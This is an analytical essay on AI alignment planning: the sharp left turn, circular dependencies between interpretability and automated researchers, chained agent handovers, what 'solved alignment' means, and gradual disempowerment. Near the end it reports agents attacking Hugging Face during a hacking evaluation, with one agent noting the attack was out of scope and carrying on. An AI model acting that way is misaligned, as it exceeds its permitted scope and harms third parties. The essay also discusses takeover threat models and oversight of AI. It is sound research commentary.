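Shah doesn't think it makes sense to have a complete plan for aligning superintelligence. He would forecast the risks for some time ahead, work out how to address them, and repeat. He says that if leaving the work to AIs counts as a plan, this should too. It also assumes that people will see each serious problem early enough to deal with it.

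### Soares's charge

In 2022 Soares went through a long list of research proposals and argued that most of them missed the hard part of alignment, which he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will suddenly extend to many new fields, but its alignment will not. Evolution similarly selected people for leaving descendants, but when people became clever enough they invented birth control.

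One proposal was to train AIs to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were planning to deceive anyone. Soares answered that nobody knows how to keep a very capable AI directed at any chosen aim, even one as simple as making diamonds, and truth is a much harder concept than diamond. The proposal therefore assumes that the hard problem is solved. Another proposal was to train a second system to report what the first one knows. Soares criticized this proposal for "assuming its way clean out of reality". He thought it worked only if the first system's abilities came gradually from training. If the first system quickly developed a whole new set of concepts, the second might no longer understand it.

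He was kinder to Wentworth, whose central hypothesis he thought was probably wrong but would solve a large part of the actual problem if it were right. He wanted more work on interpretability in general but doubted that it would be enough. To be enough, the tools would have to keep working on difficult concepts after the sharp left turn, the AI would need a design that lets people aim it, and the tools would have to give people enough understanding to aim it.

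Soares wrote most of this as conversations with imaginary versions of his colleagues, and warned that he had probably misrepresented some of them. Several replied. The researcher who wrote most of the truthfulness paper's appendix on alignment said he had never offered truthfulness as a way around the hard problems, and expected work on it to run into many of the same ones. Christiano, whose group had proposed the second system, preferred to work on the hardest difficulties he could describe concretely, and didn't yet see the sharp left turn as a recurring bottleneck. Shah agreed that the plans he favoured don't deal with such a turn, mostly because he thought it unlikely. Richard Ngo, whom Soares had also imagined, gave Soares's view perhaps a 20% chance of being right and objected mainly to his confidence.

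Soares is right that a research proposal can assume the hard part away without anyone noticing, but he is less persuasive when he treats every proposal that ignores the sharp left turn as an example. If Ngo's 20% estimate of the chance of such a turn is about right, a plan that works only without one could still work in most futures. That makes it reasonable for some people to pursue, though it would be bad if everybody did. Chen and colleagues' finding that their methods still work on models several times larger is mildly reassuring, but those models were far from the frontier, and none had suddenly acquired a new range of abilities.

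### When two solutions wait for each other

Engineers who verify large computer systems also have to reason about parts that depend on one another. Since they can rarely check the whole system at once, they check one component at a time and record what it needs from the others. This is assume-guarantee reasoning, which computer scientists developed in the 1980s. They write

⟨*A*⟩ *M* ⟨*G*⟩

to mean that any system containing the component *M* will satisfy *G*, provided that it satisfies *A*. If ⟨*A*⟩ *M*₁ ⟨*G*⟩ holds, and *M*₂ ensures *A* without assuming anything, then *M*₁ and *M*₂ together ensure *G*.

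For example, let *M*₁ be the controller of a dam's gates, which keeps the water below the top of the dam (*G*) if the water gauge is accurate (*A*). Let *M*₂ be a gauge that is accurate in all conditions. An engineer who has checked each separately can conclude that the dam won't overflow.

Now suppose the makers guarantee the gauge only while it stays dry, and the council has fixed it to the top of the dam. The controller ensures *G* if *A* holds, and the gauge ensures *A* if *G* holds. Both statements are true, but neither *A* nor *G* follows from them. If the gauge gives a false reading, the controller may let the water rise over the gauge, and then neither guarantee applies, so neither has been broken.

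Alignment researchers can end up with two plans that each depend on the other. Fully understanding a frontier model may be too much work for people, so an interpretability team might plan to leave it to automated researchers. The team building those researchers might decide that the only way to know whether to trust them is to examine them with the finished interpretability tools. Each team can truthfully say that it will succeed once the other does, but this gives neither a reason to expect success.

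Circular reasoning is sometimes valid, as Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport illustrated in 1995 with two programs. One keeps copying the value of *y* into *x*, and the other keeps copying *x* into *y*. Each program keeps its own variable at 0 as long as the other variable has been 0 so far. Both variables start at 0, so they stay at 0 forever. This argument works because each step depends only on earlier steps, and the starting values are given. Similar reasoning fails to prove that *x* will eventually be 1. It will be if *y* is ever 1, and *y* will be if *x* is ever 1, but neither program ever has a 1 to copy.

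Bowkis and colleagues' sequence of agents is a better-structured plan than hoping that interpretability and trustworthy AI researchers will eventually arrive together. People check Agent 0 with the tools they already have. Agent 0 helps them improve the tools enough to check Agent 1, Agent 1 helps with Agent 2, and so on. This is a form of induction, and it requires Agent 0 to be trustworthy to begin with and each agent to be able to assess a slightly more capable successor. Both honesty and the ability to judge the next agent must carry over at each step, because an honest agent with poor judgement could approve a dishonest successor.

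Chen and colleagues tried something like a single step by having Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had already received some alignment-related training. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, the version that Sonnet 5 trained scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The result shows that one model can train another to do well on an audit, which is impressive for a first attempt, but not that Sonnet 5 could have judged without the audit whether Opus 4.8 was safe.

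Risk also accumulates over many small steps. If each handover has a 99% chance of going well, given that all the earlier ones did, the chance that fifty in a row go well is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. To reach 95%, each handover would need a 99.9% chance, or people would have to catch and repair nine in ten of the failures before they did any harm. Making the steps smaller doesn't necessarily help. If halving the increase in capability at each step halves the risk of that step, a hundred steps at 99.5% are no safer than fifty at 99%. If it cuts the risk to a quarter, a hundred steps have a 78% chance of all going well.

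Shah makes a related point about the objection that people will get only one try with a powerful AI. He agrees that at some stage an approach that has worked on AIs that couldn't take over will have to work on one that could. But he argues that the gap between those two systems could be much smaller than the gap between today's models and superintelligence. If he is right, the step to the first AI that could take over may be no larger than the steps before it, though developers would still have to know when they had reached it.

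### Keeping track of what a plan assumes

A planner who can't yet confirm an assumption can at least monitor whether it still holds. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method for this called assumption-based planning and published it in 1993. They developed it for the US Army, whose plans had depended on the Cold War, which had ended.

The planner starts by listing the assumptions in a plan and picks out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would have to change substantially when it failed, and vulnerable if it could plausibly fail during the period the plan covers. For each of these the planner chooses signposts, which are events that would show that the assumption was becoming more or less secure. He also chooses shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, and hedging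 actions, which prepare for its failure. Applied to the three alignment plans, the method might produce something like this:

| Assumption | Signpost of trouble | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers can find and redirect an AI's search process | Redirecting works on small networks but gets harder as they grow | Study how trained networks make plans | Develop schemes that can use partial interpretability |
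| The world model includes every harm that matters | Something happens that the model had ruled out | Collect better data on rare events | Limit the AI to narrow tasks and keep a manual override |
| People can recognise bad alignment research by AIs | Reviewers miss serious errors | Improve the training and tools of reviewers | Keep people working on problems that have no benchmark |

Hedging against the possibility that the other problem stays unsolved takes money and skilled people, and a laboratory confident in its plan will be tempted to skip it. Hedges are most valuable when they don't depend on that problem being solved.

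A signpost is useful only if people see it in time, which is particularly difficult with automated research because reviewers who miss an error don't know they missed it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team uses other agents to help find them. The first team knows where the errors are, so it can count how many the second team misses. The count would cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, but a laboratory could decide in advance how many misses would make it stop handing work over to agents.

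## Assuming AI alignment is solved when planning the long-term future

People planning for the coming centuries often assume that AI alignment is solved and ask what would still need to be done. The answer depends on which of at least three things they mean by "alignment is solved."

Carlsmith's definition is the most careful. It requires that people gain the main benefits of superintelligence without losing control, and that they get a good part of those benefits from superintelligent agents. He deliberately doesn't require the agents to share human values, so people could meet his standard by controlling agents with quite different goals and getting useful work out of them. He also doesn't count handing civilisation over to a trusted AI as one of the benefits, so people would still run the world.

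Others take "solved" to mean that AI obeys a chosen operator, who might be a person, a company or a government. Commercial AI comes closest to this. Companies train their models mainly to do tasks the way users like, because it is much easier to ask people which of two poems they prefer than which of two societies.

In the most ambitious sense, solving alignment means building an AI that acts on its own to pursue ideal human values. Yudkowsky proposed one version in 2004, called coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. Soares has argued that solving alignment in this sense would guarantee a future with at least 95% of its potential value.

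| Problem | People keep control | AI obeys an operator | AI pursues ideal values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small group seizes power | Remains | Remains, and may get worse | Goes, if the AI is strong enough to stop it |
| Rival powers go to war | Remains | Remains | Goes, unless rivals have AIs with other goals |
| People mistreat digital minds | Remains | Depends on the operator | Goes |
| People act on mistaken moral views | Remains | Remains | Goes |

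The last column looks impressive only because the assumption already contains the answers, which is the trap Armstrong described.

On the weaker readings, solving alignment can make some of these problems harder. A dictator needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse orders, but obedient AI could replace them. Digital minds are programs that might have experiences, such as simulated brains or some future AIs. Nobody knows how to tell whether a program has experiences, and companies have a commercial reason to train their AIs to deny having them. If obedient AIs do have experiences, making AI obedient creates an enormous population of willing servants. Carlsmith acknowledges that this raises its own ethical questions.

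### Leaving the rest to AI

Many people think work on these other problems can wait. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Aligned superintelligence will be far better than people at solving the remaining problems.
2. People will put it to work on them.
3. Nothing irreversible will go wrong first.
4. So work on those problems today is worth very little.

The argument is sound for some problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* rejects it as a general rule but accepts it for drug discovery. Suppose a hundred chemists spend ten years searching for a drug, and AI then does the equivalent of a million researcher-years of work in its first year. If the two kinds of work are interchangeable, the chemists' 1,000 researcher-years bring the drug forward by about nine hours. Their work does almost no good unless they find a drug before the AI arrives.

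All three premises fit drug discovery unusually well. Trials show whether a drug works, many people will pay for one that does, and a drug that hasn't been found yet can still be found later.

### Whether AI will be good at philosophy

The first premise is hardest to defend for moral questions. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Dai, 2019) argues that a good long-term future depends on answering many philosophical questions that people find very hard. One such question is what counts as death for a digital mind that can be copied, run in several places and restored from a backup.

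Dai knew of five ways this might go well. People could answer the questions in advance and program the answers into the AI. They could work out how philosophical reasoning works, which he calls solving metaphilosophy, and program that in. The AI could learn to do philosophy from people or from simulations of them. The world could stop technological progress after AI arrives and spend thousands or millions of years thinking. Or AIs could obey their users, and enough users could care about these questions to keep working on them until they find the answers. Dai thought something was likely to go wrong on each route because of competition, poor coordination and the weaknesses of human users.

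A reader summarising the argument for the *Alignment Newsletter* replied that the last route would probably work. People with an obedient AI could ask it to help with metaphilosophy, which should be easier then than it is now. Dai answered that AI might speed up technology much more than philosophy. Engineers can find their mistakes by running experiments, but philosophers have no equivalent, and companies will pay more for technical ability because their customers want it.

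The reader expected the abilities of AI to resemble those of people, since developers seemed likely to produce them in a similar way. Philosophers have also published a great deal for an AI to learn from. Since people are barely capable of philosophy, there may be more room for improvement in philosophy than in engineering. The reader admitted having no good arguments for this optimism and took the prediction out of the newsletter.

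Dai also asked how anyone would know whether an AI that seemed to be helping with philosophy really was. The obedience reading doesn't resolve this, because an AI can sincerely do its best and still be wrong in ways its operator can't detect.

The experiments with automated researchers give Dai some support, since the agents did much better when they had a score to improve, and nobody can write a scoring program for population ethics. But these were early systems, so they don't show that AI will always be weak at such questions.

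People may also need less philosophy than Dai feared. One commenter pointed out that a fairly good future might require only rough answers, even if the best possible future requires exact ones. Dai agreed that there was a significant chance of getting lucky but didn't want to rely on it. The first premise is therefore much safer for problems whose solutions people can check than for other problems.

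### Assuming that people are safe

If alignment means obedience, an AI that could design a better international treaty does no good unless someone asks it for one. The second premise is then a claim about the AI's operators, who have to care about the remaining problems, listen to answers they dislike, and stay sensible while holding more power than anyone has had before.

Dai thinks AI designers too often assume that people are safe and then try to show that an AI working under them is safe too. But people learned their moral instincts in a narrow range of situations. He imagines someone playing a game on a very powerful computer who discovers that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to have feelings. The player has to decide whether he may switch the game off, and whether it matters if he saves it first but never intends to resume it, or if identical creatures are living in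 other copies of the game. Leaving it running isn't a safe choice either, because it might waste resources that could do much more good elsewhere.

A commenter objected that the danger comes from philosophical reflection, and that instincts guard against it. Someone whose grand theory implies that killing a whole class of people will bring about a golden age may still feel instinctively that the killing is wrong. This is a good objection, and Dai came to think of instinct and reflection as checks on each other. But instinct can't check a theory about copied creatures if it gives no useful guidance about them.

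One remedy would be to give power only to careful overseers, and the newsletter reader hoped that they, rather than ordinary users, would hold most of it. Dai replied that such tremendous power could corrupt the overseers. He suggested building an AI that ultimately answers to idealised people, such as simulated human minds in a safe and supportive environment, but learns from real people in the meantime. If the real people went wrong, the AI might later become capable enough to work out what the idealised people would have wanted and correct the mistake. That would help, but it replaces obedience with something much closer to the third reading, and somebody would have to decide whom to simulate and under what conditions.

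### What has to happen beforehand

The third premise fails most clearly when the danger arrives before the superintelligence that could help with it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of a group that uses moderately capable AI to take over a country. If the group succeeds, any later superintelligence there will belong to it, and nobody else will be able to ask that superintelligence to restore the balance of power.

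Sometimes the chance to prevent a danger comes well before the danger itself. The last major treaty on outer space has stayed almost unchanged for nearly sixty years, so rules that governments agree on soon could still apply when it becomes possible to claim other star systems. Institutions also take years to build, no matter how good the advice is.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of building superintelligence first. Each values a share *s* of the world's resources at √*s*, which means that the first few per cent matter much more to it than the last few. If the winner takes everything, each country expects ½ × 1 = 0.5. If they make a binding agreement that the winner will give the loser a fifth, each expects

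½ × √0.8 + ½ × √0.2 ≈ 0.67,

so both should sign. Once one of them has won, keeping everything is worth 1 to it and giving away a fifth leaves it with 0.89. It no longer has a selfish reason to agree.

A good enough forecast would have the same effect as the result. If an AI could tell one country that it was going to win, that country would refuse to sign an agreement, and the other would learn something from the refusal. So even using AI to prepare for the future could prevent an agreement that both sides would have wanted a year earlier.

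People may also wait too long to decide what an autonomous AI should aim at. In one version of coherent extrapolated volition, each person has a delegate in an imagined parliament, and the delegates bargain over what the AI should do. For years nobody noticed that the bargaining rules gave extra influence to people who want to hurt others.

A simplified example shows how that can happen. Suppose there are a hundred delegates, and if they fail to agree, the AI picks one at random and does what that delegate wants. Ninety-nine want ordinary good lives for everyone, which each of them values at 1. The other wants to torment everyone else, which they value at −1,000. Without a deal, each of the ninety-nine expects

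0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −9.01.

The other delegates would therefore accept a milder torment that is certain to happen, which they value at −9. The more cruelty a delegate wants, the more the others will concede, whereas a delegate who only wanted a bigger house could not force such a concession.

An AI that had pursued this goal perfectly would have been a disaster, even though its designers would have solved alignment as they defined it. Supporters of early work on such goals also doubt people will take their time later, even if a first AI holds off all rival projects. A coalition of governments controlling that first AI might rush to launch an autonomous AI before an election removes one of the coalition's members. Asking an AI assistant to work out "what we want" doesn't avoid the choice either, because people would still have to specify who "we" are and how to settle disagreements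 among us.

The argument about assistants is less convincing than the one about haste. Finding the flaw in the parliament took years, but anyone can check it once somebody has pointed it out. AI could probably help find similar flaws without first having a complete account of what people want.

When *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* appeared on the EA Forum in March 2025, Greg Colbourn objected in a comment that it had little practical value because it assumed that people can align or control superintelligence. The objection is fair for rules on sharing out distant galaxies, because those rules will matter little if people lose control of superintelligence. It is weaker for the early dangers, because a group could use AI to seize a country even if nobody ever learns to control superintelligence.

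The conclusion that work on the remaining problems is worth little therefore holds for only some of them. Planners would do better to ask, for each problem, whether someone could still solve it after superintelligence arrives and would want to.

### Losing influence to obedient machines

The argument for waiting also assumes that people who have aligned their AIs will still be in charge. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people might lose their influence even if no AI rebels.

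Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, and Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons for this. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. The systems also need people in order to work. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and she can pay for it because somebody needs her work too. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

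If AI does the work more cheaply, the second reason no longer holds and the first becomes much weaker. Workers whom nobody needs can't strike effectively. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens think. Expecting AI to replace workers can also make it happen sooner, because students and employers stop investing in skills that AI may soon have.

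Aligning each AI with its owner doesn't prevent any of this. Suppose two firms compete, and the directors of one insist on checking every decision their AI makes. The other firm decides faster, takes the first firm's customers and drives it out of business, even though both AIs did what their owners wanted. The successful firm can then spend its profits persuading politicians and the public not to interfere.

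People might not notice their share of income shrinking at first, because they could be getting richer. If the economy grows fifty-fold while people's total income triples, a 60% share of all income falls to 3.6%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford to live. A share of 3.6% could buy everybody a very comfortable life, so a lot depends on whether people could defend that share without any economic power.

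Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks their scenario unfolds too smoothly, because every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides into disaster without meaningful opposition. He points out that people have always had some say in how they use technology, and borrows the historian Alex Roland's image that an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

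Jedlička also stresses that people respond to what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. In the same way, the expectation of very powerful AI could set off major social conflict before the AI exists. He calls this a social singularity and thinks it could cause some of the most serious disruption.

Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and resist, but argued that resistance is hard because pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. Jedlička is right that they describe the pressures in much more detail than the resistance, but he doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Its success probably depends on timing, because a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. People who wait until machines can do their jobs will already have lost one of their best ways to object.

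Kulveit and colleagues expect a quiet loss of influence and Jedlička expects a fight, but neither expects obedient AI to solve the problem. Their disagreement therefore matters less to someone deciding whether alignment can be the only priority.

### An assumption that may never come true

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that no one can solve alignment once and for all. One reason is that using AI can change the values by which people judge it. For example, people who deal with AI agents every day may come to accept that agents should make more decisions.

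Nobody can give a general guarantee that an AI will do no harm, because theorists have proved that no procedure can decide this for every sufficiently expressive program. Rare failures also add up. If people use an AI a billion times a day and it fails once in a million uses, it will fail about a thousand times a day.

Großmann accepts that the theorems concern the worst case, and that people may be able to verify particular systems for limited purposes, but he rules out a guarantee that covers every situation an AI might meet. Carlsmith's definition doesn't require such a guarantee. People could keep control of their AIs and enjoy the benefits without proof that this will continue, just as they fly in aeroplanes without proof that none will crash. So "alignment is unsolvable" and "suppose alignment is solved" can be compatible, because they use different definitions of solving alignment.

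But Großmann's argument is a problem for plans that treat solving alignment as a one-time event. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants developers to stop until they have solved alignment. If each new model or use can raise the problem again, somebody has to decide what would be enough for developers to resume, and then keep checking. Großmann fears that waiting for a final solution will delay measures that society already needs. That is a risk, although governments could stop AI development and strengthen their institutions at the same time.

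He also argues that alignment wouldn't be sufficient, partly because well-behaved agents can form a badly behaved organisation, as Shen and colleagues' experiment illustrated. In his clearest example, which involves only one simple program, two districts have the same amount of crime, and the program sends every patrol to the one with more recorded crime. One district starts with 11 recorded crimes and the other with 10. The patrols go to the first district and record more crimes there, so its total rises to 20, then 50, then 100, while the other stays at 10. The program has followed its instructions and every record is accurate, but the police now believe that the first district is ten times as dangerous as the second.

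Perhaps a properly aligned AI would notice the loop and warn the police, but then "aligned" includes foreseeing how a whole society will react to each decision, and people are much less likely to ever build such an AI.

### Questions for a solved world

Supposing that alignment is solved is still a good way to find out which problems are distinct from it. This is partly what Kulveit and colleagues did when they set rebellious AI aside and looked for what could still go wrong. Their findings would be worth knowing even if nobody ever aligns a superintelligence.

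The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the supposition much further in *Deep Utopia* (2024). His earlier book *Superintelligence* made many people worry that AI would take over. In the later book, he supposes that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and share its benefits, and asks what they would then do with their lives.

Losing paid work is the smaller part of the problem, since people could still exercise, garden and raise children. But with sufficiently advanced technology, a pill could replace the exercise, and a machine might be a better gardener or even, in some respects, a better parent. People would then have no practical need to make an effort. Bostrom asks whether such lives could still have purpose, for example through games or traditions that count only if people keep them up themselves.

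No method of controlling AI would answer Bostrom's question, and a planner who thought only about takeover might never ask it. Bostrom can also assume a great deal at little risk, because nothing his readers have to do now would be a mistake if his assumptions turned out false. But his question can probably wait, since people in a solved world would have plenty of time and very good advice to help them consider it.

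### Which world to plan for

Some people now expect alignment to be solved, rather than only assuming it for the sake of planning. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, agarriga argues that AI systems are already learning to do what people intend, and describes these systems as really nice and somewhat naive.

Others share this belief but feel obliged to ignore it. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a researcher who was fairly sure that alignment would be solved by default. Whenever he said so, people asked whether he was really more than 99% sure, and whether he shouldn't keep working because of the remaining 1%. The essay grants that 1% of something huge is still huge, but argues that people should notice when their top priority has become perhaps a hundred times less important.

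Suppose a team can work either on alignment or on institutions that would share power fairly once alignment is solved. Its work on alignment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a future worth 100 units if nobody else solves the problem, and adds nothing if somebody else does. Work on institutions has a 1 in 2,000 chance of adding 30 units, but only if somebody solves alignment.

| Chance that others solve alignment | Expected value of alignment work | Expected value of work on institutions |
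|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.050 | 0.0075 |
| 70% | 0.030 | 0.0105 |
| 90% | 0.010 | 0.0135 |
| 99% | 0.001 | 0.0149 |

If there is a 70% chance that others will solve alignment, the team still does nearly three times as much good by working on alignment as by planning institutions for a world where it is solved. At 99%, work on institutions does about fifteen times as much good as work on alignment. The two are equal at about 87%. The team should therefore consider both how likely each world is and how much it could change there.

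The second of these is easy to get wrong. If alignment isn't solved by default, that may be because it is extremely hard, in which case one more team is unlikely to make the difference. If the team's chance of success in that world is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, work on institutions is already more than three times better at a 70% chance that alignment is solved by default. People who say they are working for the 1% of worlds where their work matters should ask what those worlds are like and whether their work would succeed there.

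There is also some reason to doubt the 99% probability. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, called the attack a misalignment incident. Großmann quotes one agent that described the attack as outside the intended scope, noted that other agents were doing it, and carried on. This incident makes 99% hard to defend, though it doesn't refute agarriga, since most AI systems do what their users intend most of the time.

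Choosing what to study is also different from choosing what to do. A government might consider giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts. Suppose this would improve the future by 1 unit if the AIs are aligned, because they have interests that deserve protection, and cost 20 units if they aren't, because they would use it to gain power. With a 90% chance that they are aligned, the expected result is

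0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1.

The loss might be smaller, since AIs that can pursue their goals openly have less reason to deceive anyone. But on these figures, a team could sensibly spend years designing such rights assuming alignment is solved, and still advise the government not to grant them until the chance that it is solved is above about 95%.
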